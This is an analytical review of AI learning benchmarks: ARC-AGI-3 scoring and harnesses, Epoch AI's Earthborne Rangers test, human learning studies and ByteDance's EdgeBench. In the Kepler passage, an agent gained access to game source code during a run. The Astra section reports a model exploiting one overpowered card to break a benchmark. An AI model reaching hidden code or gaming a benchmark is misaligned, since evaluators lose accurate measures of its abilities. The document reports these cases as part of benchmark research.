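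Suppose the baseline is 40 moves. An AI that spends 30 moves finding out what the keys do and then wins in another 50 has used 80, so it scores $(40/80)^2$, or 25%. With 400 moves it would score 1%. The maximum score is 115%, which any AI that wins in 37 or fewer moves gets, so one that needed 37 moves scores the same as one that needed ten.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI that completes only the first five of six levels gets at most 15/21, or 71%. The total score is the average over all games.

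ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula lets a bonus on one level make up for a shortfall on another, so an AI can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. In a six-level game, an AI with the maximum score on the first five levels could use 26% more moves than the baseline on the last and still get 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) describes a score of 100% more strictly, as meaning that the AI matched the baseline on every level.

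To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a run once the AI has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. Completing the level after that would earn less than 4%, so the technical report calls the loss negligible. The loss is negligible on that level, but a player has to finish each level to reach the next, so a model that learns slowly at first also loses any chance to do better later. This seems a real drawback in a test of learning.

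### The human baseline

Launch coverage and later reports describe the baseline differently because ARC Prize changed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (March 2026) gives the original rule, which used the second-best of ten first-time players and capped the score for each level at 100%. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player because it had found a level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution, so a baseline near the best human run partly measured luck. It also raised the cap to 115%. Together, the two changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, far too little to explain the later gains.

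The median covers only people who completed the level. If four people did, the baseline is the third-fastest. This leaves out the many people who got stuck. ARC Prize's counts for the public games add up to 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) ended with the game solved. Two of 14 players finished bp35, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one.

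The baseline therefore represents a typical successful player, a higher standard than a typical player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The human players had little reason to save moves. ARC Prize paid them a fixed fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they took. Pressing a key to see what it does takes a fraction of a second, which is faster than working out what it will probably do. Some players did restart levels to finish them more efficiently, but I expect most people would use fewer moves if they were paid to. Some players who failed may have lost interest, since the median unsuccessful play lasted 5.9 minutes and players had at least 20 minutes.

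### Results from March to November 2026

The table combines launch scores from the technical report with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for Astra, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 | 0.1–0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
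| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long working history with a summary. ARC Prize doesn't state which harness produced each of the later scores. It lists an overall score of 99.95% for GPT-6, close to Astra's result with the provider's harness, so the other near-perfect scores probably come from similar conditions.

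Many smaller models still can't play these games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. Inkling nearly matched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier set of static puzzles (81.7% against 83.9%), but Sonnet scored 72.44% on the games. So a model that can work out a rule from given examples doesn't necessarily seem able to find one by acting, although different harnesses could explain part of the gap.

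At its highest reasoning setting and with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because it thought an AI that could solve a game might still need much more exploration than a person. Programs that try everything still need much more, but leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

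### How much of the gain comes from the harness?

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output text.

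The Decoder reports ARC Prize's reply, which was that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. Astra's results differ greatly between them:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
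| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed the extra reasoning with the provider's harness, but more reasoning generally helped a lot with the standard one, perhaps because the model then had to reconstruct so much at each move.

The newer model probably matters more than the harness, though the harness clearly matters too. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra in the standard harness adds 55 points, while changing the harness for Astra at its maximum setting adds 36. Better memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, even on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

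The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing ls20 remembers why they made the last move without having to write it down first. The standard harness is useful for testing whether a model can decide for itself what is worth recording. ARC Prize thinks a future human-level AI should be able to manage under those conditions too.

### Schema and the public games

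The provider's harness has no special features for learning the rules of a game, but other harnesses do. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next screen after any action. The harness runs this program on every move so far and reports each wrong prediction. Once the program correctly predicts every screen so far, the model can use it to search for a winning sequence without making any moves in the game itself. The harness then plays the sequence and stops as soon as a screen differs from the program's prediction.

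Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the 25 public games in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary harness for programming, and 99.2% in Schema. It used 57% of the human total of moves. To find out which parts helped, Zeng and colleagues ran reduced versions with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten longest games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
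| No search for a plan | 59.2% |
| Written notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking during play | 52.4% |

Without checking during play, the model assumed that the refuelling stations in the game ls20 could be used repeatedly. It carried on for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

A much simpler harness achieves nearly as much. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a complete log of their moves that they could search with code. On the public games, agents with the log scored an average of 18 points higher than the same agents without it. Fable 5 reached 97.4%, counting the better of two runs. Complete records may therefore account for much of the improvement from these harnesses, although some agents wrote their own simulators of the game and used the log to test them.

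All these scores are for games that the harness builders could study, and ARC Prize doesn't count them as evidence of general ability. Its technical report describes a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. This example doesn't fully support the report's conclusion that gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Neither game was among the three that the builders had been asked to target, so the example shows a harness helping unevenly on new games.

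A more serious problem is that some perfect scores leave out most of the moves the agent made while learning the game. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) reports a score of 100.00% for Claude Opus 5 on the public games, even though two levels took more moves than the human baseline. In Wu's system, the agent first works out the game and then writes a list of moves for each level, which the harness plays from the start. Only those moves count toward the score. When GPT-5.6 Sol used the same system, its scored levels took 8,400 moves, but the full runs took 35,896. Wu also discarded an earlier perfect run because the agent had gained access to source code.

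ARC Prize's official tests count every move from the AI's first encounter with a game. Astra's 51.7% reduction in moves therefore takes its exploration into account, and is much better evidence of fast learning than a perfect score from a replay.

### Learning the rules or planning the moves?

Even an accurate count of moves reflects both how quickly an AI finds out the rules and how well it uses them to choose a short route. An AI could learn the rules no faster than a person and still win in fewer moves by planning better.

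One case in the Schema experiments suggests that planning can make a large difference. When the version without search reached the fifth level of ls20, its program correctly predicted all 252 moves recorded so far, so nothing in the record showed an error in its rules. That version still needed 233 moves to finish the level, while full Schema needed 65. This is one level with one model, but some of Astra's advantage over people could also come from better planning. Comparing the number of moves each player makes before their predictions become reliable would help to settle this.

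Prior knowledge raises a similar difficulty because, under Chollet's definition, needing little experience is less impressive if earlier training already covered similar tasks. Developers have had the public games since March and could have generated thousands of imitations to train on. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ends before the public release score at most 30% in the basic harness. Training on imitations would explain this, but so would the fact that later models are better at most things.

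Results on a different set of games make it less likely that imitation explains everything. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, presents its games as strings of letters, numbers and symbols. In one game, the player chooses strings to test against a hidden rule, then classifies new ones and loses a life for each mistake. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games in the basic harness at its maximum setting, and all 21 with Schema. A wrong classification reflects a misunderstood rule more directly than a long route through a maze does, so these results are some evidence that Astra is good at learning rules as well as planning.

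### A few hundred dollars a game

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games used for official scores. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 27 times as much.

But Astra won nearly all its games and most people didn't. People solved the public games 42% of the time, so ARC Prize paid them about $35 per solved game, including the $5 bonus. The private games are harder, so the figure for those is probably higher. Astra therefore costs at most about ten times as much as a person per solved game.

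ARC Prize also estimates that a player's brain would use 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. This figure is interesting for comparing brains with computers, but hiring a person would cost more.

The cost may fall quickly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that scored 99.0% on the public games for $400, or $16 per game, which is close to what ARC Prize paid a person to try one. However, the developer reported that result, and the public games are easier and were available for study.

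None of this affects Astra's score, because action efficiency excludes computation by design. The result is evidence that a model can replace a good deal of experience with thought.

### Fixed rules and small worlds

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are closed and deterministic and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Determinism can reduce the number of samples an AI needs. If a button opens a door in one of these games, it will do so every time in the same situation, so a single press can show what it does. If the button worked only 70% of the time, an AI would need dozens of presses to distinguish it from one that worked half the time.

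Schema's checks depend on this regularity because they require a program to match every recorded move. In a world with random events, even a correct theory would sometimes fail. Many real tasks also lack an undo button or a screen that shows when you've succeeded. An engineer repairing an office network may not know for days whether the repair has worked.

Larger games address part of this objection. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms containing 100 gems. Using Schema, Astra collected 33 gems in 27,819 moves over 36 hours. The top 50 human players collected a median of 29 gems and made 65,876 moves on average. After 20,673 moves, Astra had 30 gems with Schema and 23 with OpenAI's ordinary programming harness. Astra therefore seems able to keep learning in a world much bigger than an ARC-AGI-3 game, although it failed to collect two thirds of the gems.

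## Do models improve when they play the same long game again and again?

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model handles a game it has never seen, but not whether the model would play better the next time. EBR-bench, which Epoch AI released in July 2026, tests whether models improve when they play the same long board game ten times. At first, practice made no visible difference. By October, several models were completing two to five more of the game's 21 objectives with practice than without it.

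### Why an obscure board game?

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes missions. A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the test covers only the first five days, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers because it wanted a game that models would play badly at first but could plausibly get better at. The game is fairly obscure, so models are less likely to know good strategies from their training. It consists almost entirely of cards and requires little spatial reasoning, so models are also less likely to fail just because they are worse with images than with text, as many are. It combines long-term strategy, such as choosing a deck of cards before play begins, with tactical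 decisions on every turn.

### Ten playthroughs and a folder of notes

This test measures experience in playthroughs, and a normal run, which Epoch AI calls a sample, has ten. Epoch AI tells the model that only the last two count, so it can use the first eight to experiment. The model's score is the number of objectives it completes in the better of the last two. The 21 objectives are a mix of missions, rewards and notable story events. The model gets the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but it has to discover the objectives itself.

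During a run, the model can carry lessons forward only in its context and its notes. The harness normally compacts the working history at 250,000 tokens, which happens several times in a single playthrough. To preserve specific information, the model has to save it in a folder of notes. A discovery in the second playthrough will probably help in the ninth only if the model records it, keeps the note through later revisions, and uses it.

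### July 2026: thirty playthroughs without improvement

In the launch version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the game up to 30 times in a row. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below 20, the score of the one experienced human player Epoch AI consulted. Each model had only one to three such runs, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, but probably not a large one.

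The models' main weakness was a part of the game called fatigue. When a creature or obstacle harms the player, cards move from the top of the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards all at once. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula for a 24-card deck:

$$\text{rounds per day}\approx\frac{24}{1+f}$$

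Here $f$ is the average fatigue per round, and the 1 is presumably the card a player draws each round in normal play.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 39 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |

The expert gets almost twice as many rounds as the models to complete objectives. An expert deals with nearby threats efficiently before pursuing an objective, while the models often went straight for the objective and took the damage. Over 30 playthroughs, each model reached the end of 150 days, so it had plenty of evidence that it was losing time to fatigue.

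Low fatigue doesn't always mean good play, though. In playthroughs 21 to 24 of one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had very little fatigue because it ended each day as quickly as possible to reach the scored playthroughs, wasting four chances to practise.

The models also experimented too little with their decks. The maximum score with the best deck may be twice that with the worst, and even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck. In their practice playthroughs, models used their most common type between 50% and 100% of the time. Newer models were no better at experimenting, and Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2.

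To find out whether poor notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. That is a small gain from a guide that Epoch AI considers close to an answer key, and it suggests that even excellent notes wouldn't have helped these models much. They had trouble both discovering advice and applying it. A later version with a specific deck and step-by-step instructions had a larger effect, so part of the difficulty was probably turning general advice into particular moves.

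Epoch AI took the flat scores as evidence that models are still fairly limited by what they were trained on. It acknowledged that a better harness might bring out more ability, but a few informal trials with code execution and the programming harnesses Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference.

### Subtracting what a model could do without practice

A high score after ten playthroughs may only reflect a high starting score, and models can get much better at a game from one release to the next. In October 2026, the best models won more than 90% of their games of Slay the Spire, a computer card game, at its easiest setting. A few months earlier, models could barely win, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarising that researcher's work.

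At the end of July, Epoch AI therefore introduced a learning score:

$$L=B_{10}-B_2$$

$B_{10}$ is the model's best score in the last two playthroughs of a ten-playthrough run. $B_2$ is its best score in a separate run of only two playthroughs, in which it is told it has to do well immediately. If a model reaches 12 objectives after eight practice playthroughs and 9 without them, its learning score is 3. Taking the better of two playthroughs raises a score partly through luck, but this applies to both terms, so it should roughly cancel out.

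Epoch AI calculated the score differently for people, because they can't forget a game after ten playthroughs and start again. It subtracted each person's best score in their first two playthroughs from their best score in the two that counted. It could have asked a separate group to play only twice, but with so few people, differences in ability between the groups might have hidden the effect of practice.

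The human version may overstate how much people learned, since they knew that their first playthroughs didn't count. If someone could have scored 6 at the start by trying hard, but scored 3 while exploring and later reached 13, their learning score would be 10, even though practice raised the score they could get by only 7. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem but thinks it is limited, because beginners would score poorly anyway and a review of the games found nobody treating the early ones as throwaways.

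Both versions also miss much of what a player learns during the first two playthroughs. These take several hours, and a person probably learns most of the rules in that time. Someone who mastered the whole game on the first evening would have a learning score near zero.

### Thirteen human players

Epoch AI recruited 15 people for the human baseline, which ran from 15 July to 15 August 2026, through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. It excluded two who dropped out early. The other 13 had varying experience with games in general and with Earthborne Rangers. They played a text version that ran on the same engine as the models' version, and had almost exactly the same information as the models.

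Players earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They received a 25% bonus for scoring at least 10 objectives, which Epoch AI described as "better than AI", or 50% for scoring at least 15. Players who ran short of time could finish early, but they had to announce beforehand that their next two playthroughs would count, so that no one could stop after a lucky result.

These players had more reason to do well than the people who tested ARC-AGI-3, who earned the same however many moves they used. But there were only 13 of them, and acquaintances of people who build board game tests are probably better at board games than most people. Their average is best read as what interested and well-paid players can achieve. The best human score is 21 out of 21.

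### Astra and the overpowered card

In September, however, GPT-6 Astra completed all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, Epoch AI reported in October. With this card, a player has much less need to manage fatigue or travel efficiently. Earlier models had used it without taking full advantage of it, though the best human player had also exploited it.

Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September and removed it from the reference material. Epoch AI considered the strategy legitimate but wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of "one weird trick". Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes Astra's approach as a creative way to break the benchmark.

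A reasonable argument against the ban is that the eight unscored playthroughs are an opportunity to look for an unusually strong strategy, and Astra found one that other models had overlooked. But its perfect scores don't show how it found the strategy. If Astra worked it out by reading the card before playing, that was impressive reasoning but not learning from experience. Comparing ten playthroughs with two, while the card was still allowed, would help show whether Astra learned the strategy by playing.

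The ban also puts models at a disadvantage against people, because the best human player had the card and newer models don't. It probably affects comparisons between models less. Epoch AI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 without the card, and found that losing it made no significant difference to several leading models other than Astra. Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has seen leading models score above the median person on average, and occasionally match the best person's score.

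### The first gains from practice

At the end of July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other leading models had completed two to three more. Epoch AI has found that more capable models take better notes and tend to have higher learning scores.

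A gain of five objectives is nearly a quarter of the total, and more than the original strategy guide added for older models. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because this is the best result from several models and settings, and Epoch AI now usually runs each only five times.

For some models, changing when the harness summarises the game history affects the score about as much as eight playthroughs of practice did for most leading models in October. In August, Epoch AI compared this summarising, called compaction, at 250,000 tokens and at about 90% of each model's context window. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (about 2.8 objectives) and Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower (about 2.5 objectives). Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed by less than one objective.

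In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives, unless that gain depended on its particular setting. If the title's comparison with people uses Epoch AI's usual learning scores, the human figure may be too high, in which case the models would be even closer to people than the title suggests.

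Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, five points above the previous record, held by Astra. That fits the pattern of better models learning more from practice, but one model isn't much evidence.

### Does the test hold models back?

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to review the first version of the test in July. The auditors admired it as a game benchmark. They found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed on 27 August, after the human players had finished. Their main criticism was that the arrangements for notes and compaction made models look worse at learning than they were.

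| Generality Labs' suggestion | Epoch AI's response |
|---|---|
| Run models without notes or compaction to isolate their effects | Compared ten playthroughs with two instead |
| Make models reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because they cost a lot and had little effect |
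| Warn models before compaction and fit it between playthroughs | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of that ability |
| Use one compaction method for every model | Declined, because users would normally have the developer's own method |

The auditors had seen models leave contradictions in their notes and fill them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. Reorganising the notes regularly might have helped, but then any improvement would have been partly due to the harness.

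Comparing ten playthroughs with two shows whether practice helps, which matters more for sample efficiency than the effect of notes. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the shorter run removes most of the practice as well as most of the notes. Epoch AI also argues that switching off notes and compaction entirely would make the game impractical to play, since even one playthrough needs several compactions.

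The trial of 18 playthroughs is weak evidence about current models. Epoch AI dropped it on 22 September after consistently finding no effect, but models that gain nothing from ten playthroughs are unlikely to gain much from 18. Newer models that learn from practice might keep improving.

Epoch AI mostly tested models the way people are likely to use them, with simple software and the developer's own memory features. It accepts that the test probably doesn't measure the most a model could learn. A good learning score is therefore fairly convincing evidence that a model can learn the game, but a score of zero could mean either that it can't or that it keeps bad notes. This matters if someone wants to use a score of zero to rule out the possibility that a model will gain dangerous abilities after release.

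The September update also added a version in which a model can direct up to four subagents, each able to play its own game. Epoch AI had noticed models repeating the same strategies and wanted to see whether subagents would explore more. The main leaderboard still uses a single agent.

### How people and models learn simpler games

*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which were leading models before 2025. The main game was Twenty Questions, with a fixed list of 157 possible words. Halving the list with every question always narrows it to one word within eight questions, so there is a good strategy to discover.

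After five practice games, each model wrote itself a strategy, which improved its later scores by 4% to 6%. When it wrote a strategy from the rules alone, its scores were 9% to 48% worse, so the models seem to have learned something from playing. The strategies written after practice mostly helped the models identify the category of the word sooner, instead of guessing specific objects too early.

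In a second game, Who Is Undercover, players give clues about a secret word and try to work out who has a different one. Claude's win rate rose from 12.5% to 15.6%, a relative increase of 25% but a difference of only one game in 32. In a smaller comparison, two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, won less often with their own strategies than without them.

Wang and colleagues also extended Twenty Questions to 50 games in a row. Claude benefited most in the first five games, and its lead over a version without memory then shrank. DeepSeek got worse after five games, perhaps because errors accumulated as it revised its strategy. Eight students played 20 games each, and all finished with a higher average reward than Claude. Several came close to the reward they would get if every question halved the remaining possibilities.

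This is good evidence that the students played better than Claude, but weaker evidence that they learned faster, because an average over all the games includes any advantage they had in the first one. However, the researchers did see people improve noticeably after a single game. The models in this study are also more than a year old, and newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 made much better use of feedback in the Seq@K tests.

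People vary a lot too. In *Language and Experience* (2025), players had ten lives to learn each of ten unfamiliar games, and the median participant solved nine. A program the researchers built, which explicitly accounted for how much information each action would provide, solved all ten. In one game, players had to find out what happens when different objects are combined. A quarter of the participants tested combinations systematically and learned about as efficiently as the program, while 40% solved fewer than two of the game's four levels.

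### Obvious moves and better ones

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied how players' decisions change with practice, not only whether they win, in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*. They collected 709 playthroughs from 32 master's and doctoral students, each of whom played one of three games and reported no recent experience of it.

Each game has an obvious move that often turns out badly. In Othello, played here on a six-by-six board, beginners like to flip as many opposing discs as they can, but this can leave them with few good moves later. In Four in a Row, they extend or block the most visible line and may miss a threat that takes several moves to develop. In CircleCat, where the player builds walls to trap a cat, beginners tend to build right next to the cat, when a wall further away might close off several escape routes.

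The researchers defined a trap as a position where the obvious move is much worse than the best one available. They then measured how often players avoided traps:

$$\text{trap avoidance}=\frac{\text{traps where the player's move beat the obvious one}}{\text{all traps the player met}}$$

The typical student improved on this measure within the first ten games, though progress in CircleCat was uneven. More specific measures also improved for most students between their early and final games:

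| Game | What improved | Students who improved |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Choosing the best column | 12 of 12 |
| Four in a Row | Using central columns early | 12 of 12 |
| Four in a Row | Choosing well in critical positions | 11 of 12 |
| Othello | Choosing well in critical positions | 10 of 11 |
| Othello | Keeping more moves available than the opponent | 7 of 11 |
| CircleCat | Making the cat's escape route longer | 9 of 9 |
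| CircleCat | Cutting off exits | 9 of 9 |
| CircleCat | Shrinking the area the cat can reach | 8 of 9 |

If practice made no difference and each student were equally likely to improve or get worse, at least seven of 11 would improve about 27% of the time. So the result for available moves in Othello is weak evidence that practice helps. All 12 would improve on a given measure only once in 4,096 times, so the results for Four in a Row are hard to attribute to luck.

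Guo and colleagues then tested four agent designs that store lessons from earlier games: CEL, EvoTest, Evolver and ReasoningBank. The agents played 128 games, compared with an average of 22 per student. They sometimes improved, but the gains were erratic and often disappeared. An agent would find a better way to play and later return to the same kind of mistake.

The agents' records suggest several causes. In Four in a Row, an agent might say it was blocking a threat but miscalculate where its piece would land. Agents also had trouble judging which legal move would be best in the long run. They wrote down sensible principles, such as keeping enough moves available in Othello, but didn't turn them into a check to perform before each move. Even after collecting many lessons, they could still run out of good moves near the end of an Othello game.

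Since Othello and Four in a Row are well-known games, some of those principles may have come from pretraining rather than the agents' own experience. That would help explain how an agent can describe good strategy without playing well. Similarly, in the July results from Earthborne Rangers, models completed only a few more objectives when they were given an expert's advice.

The students in the study usually began to change how they played within ten games, while none of the four agent designs, each with a different way of storing lessons, reliably kept its improvements over 128 games. The study tested only these four designs, so it doesn't show that language models in general can't learn these games. The researchers also chose games in which beginners tend to make a particular kind of mistake, and they note that some people may learn in ways their measures don't capture.

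## Do models learn from feedback on professional and scientific work?

When AI agents can submit work, see its score and revise it, their scores on long professional and scientific tasks keep rising for many hours. Some of that rise comes from learning and some from having more time to finish the job, and most tests don't separate the two.

### Twelve hours with a grader

In July 2026, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released *EdgeBench*, a collection of 134 tasks that each give an agent at least 12 hours of work. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which ByteDance recorded their time.

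| Family | Tasks | Example | Main source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Forecasting battery health | Checks against held-back data |
| Software engineering | 36 | Designing a processor | Tests and speed measurements |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 | Planning vehicle routes | Scores on trial problems |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | Auditing claims for fraud | Critique based on grading criteria |
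| Formal mathematics | 13 | Proving the prime number theorem | A proof checker |
| Games | 8 | NetHack | Game scores |

An agent can test its own work any number of times. It can also submit the work to a separate grader, which runs hidden tests and returns whatever the task allows, such as a score, an error message or a hint. ByteDance measures experience in hours, so one hour of experience may include a single submission or dozens.

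Five models worked on every task, normally three times for 12 hours each, which comes to about 24,000 hours. ByteDance also ran some tasks for 28 or 72 hours, and puts the total at roughly 38,000. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
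| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

GLM-5.1 was 11 points behind GPT-5.5 after both two hours and twelve hours. Most of the gap between the models appeared in the first two hours, and it isn't clear how much of it came from prior knowledge and how much from learning in that time.

ByteDance also measured the share of submissions that beat the agent's previous best. GPT-5.4 had the highest share but finished nine points behind GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 came first while submitting less often than GPT-5.5. I think this share is a weak measure of learning because it counts a tiny gain the same as a huge one, and an agent can raise it by submitting only when it is confident.

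### A formula for average progress

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's progress closely follows the curve

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the best score so far after $t$ hours. $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ controls how steeply it climbs. For example, a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.97 come within 0.3 points of every score that *EdgeBench* lists for Opus 4.8 between two and twelve hours. With those values, another 12 hours would add less than two points.

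ByteDance derives the curve from a theory in which a task consists of many small achievements, and each one makes some of the others easier. Once a program runs at all, for instance, an agent can start to debug it. If $x$ is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, the theory gives

$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t}=\beta x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again at the end because little is left to learn. The theory uses the logarithm of time because it assumes that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required.

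The fit has an average $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect, but the scoring and averaging make a close fit likely. A best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging 402 runs per model smooths out nearly all other irregularities. The curves for individual tasks have long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the fit improves steadily as more tasks are included in the average.

Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The typical error was 0.390 points for ByteDance's curve and between 0.398 and 0.404 for the three alternatives. One of these, the Weibull curve, can describe, as a special case, an agent that makes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, as in pass@k. So we can't tell from the curve's shape whether the agents were learning. ByteDance accepts that its data can't distinguish between the main candidates and prefers its own curve because of the theory behind it.

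The formula seems useful for forecasting. Fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the average scores up to hour 12 with a typical error below one point. But Opus 4.8 gained only about three points over that period, so a forecast of no change would also have been fairly close.

### Experience against fresh starts

A more direct test of learning used Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. The agent either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, with only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best of six attempts averaged 36.1, so luck over repeated attempts can't explain all of the improvement.

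But the agent in the continuous runs kept its files as well as its experience, so it could have got further than an agent that had to start over, even if it learned nothing. Letting the agent keep its notes but not its unfinished work would help to separate the effect of learning from the effect of continuing earlier work.

*EdgeBench* also compared Opus 4.8 with context windows of one million and 200,000 tokens. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. If the larger window helped mainly by preserving experience, I would expect its advantage to grow during the run.

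ByteDance researchers claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. To reduce the effect of prior knowledge, they chose 18 tasks on which all the models' first submissions scored about the same, averaging roughly 7 out of 100. They measured how much the scores rose over two hours. This gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

This seems to conflict with the results from Epoch AI's board game, where newer models learned no faster than older ones as of July. One possible explanation is that models with similar first scores may differ in what they already know. A first submission that scores 7 may be little more than a file in the right format, and a newer model that already knows how to do the work would then improve quickly without learning much from feedback. Newer models might also work faster, but that can't be the whole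 explanation, because a larger share of their submissions improved on their previous best.

### One run, from 42.8 to 67.0

ByteDance traced one GPT-5.5 run in detail. The task was to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, using data from the LIGO detectors at Hanford and Livingston. The grader scored the waveform at each detector (15% each), a chart of each waveform's frequencies over time (20% each), and the speed and separation of the two black holes that produced the waves (30%).

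The agent's first valid submission scored 42.8. Within its first 11 submissions, it replaced a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency and reached about 47. It then split the mismatch in the waveforms into smaller problems, such as locating the signal in the data and aligning the two detectors. After another 40 submissions, it reached 52.3.

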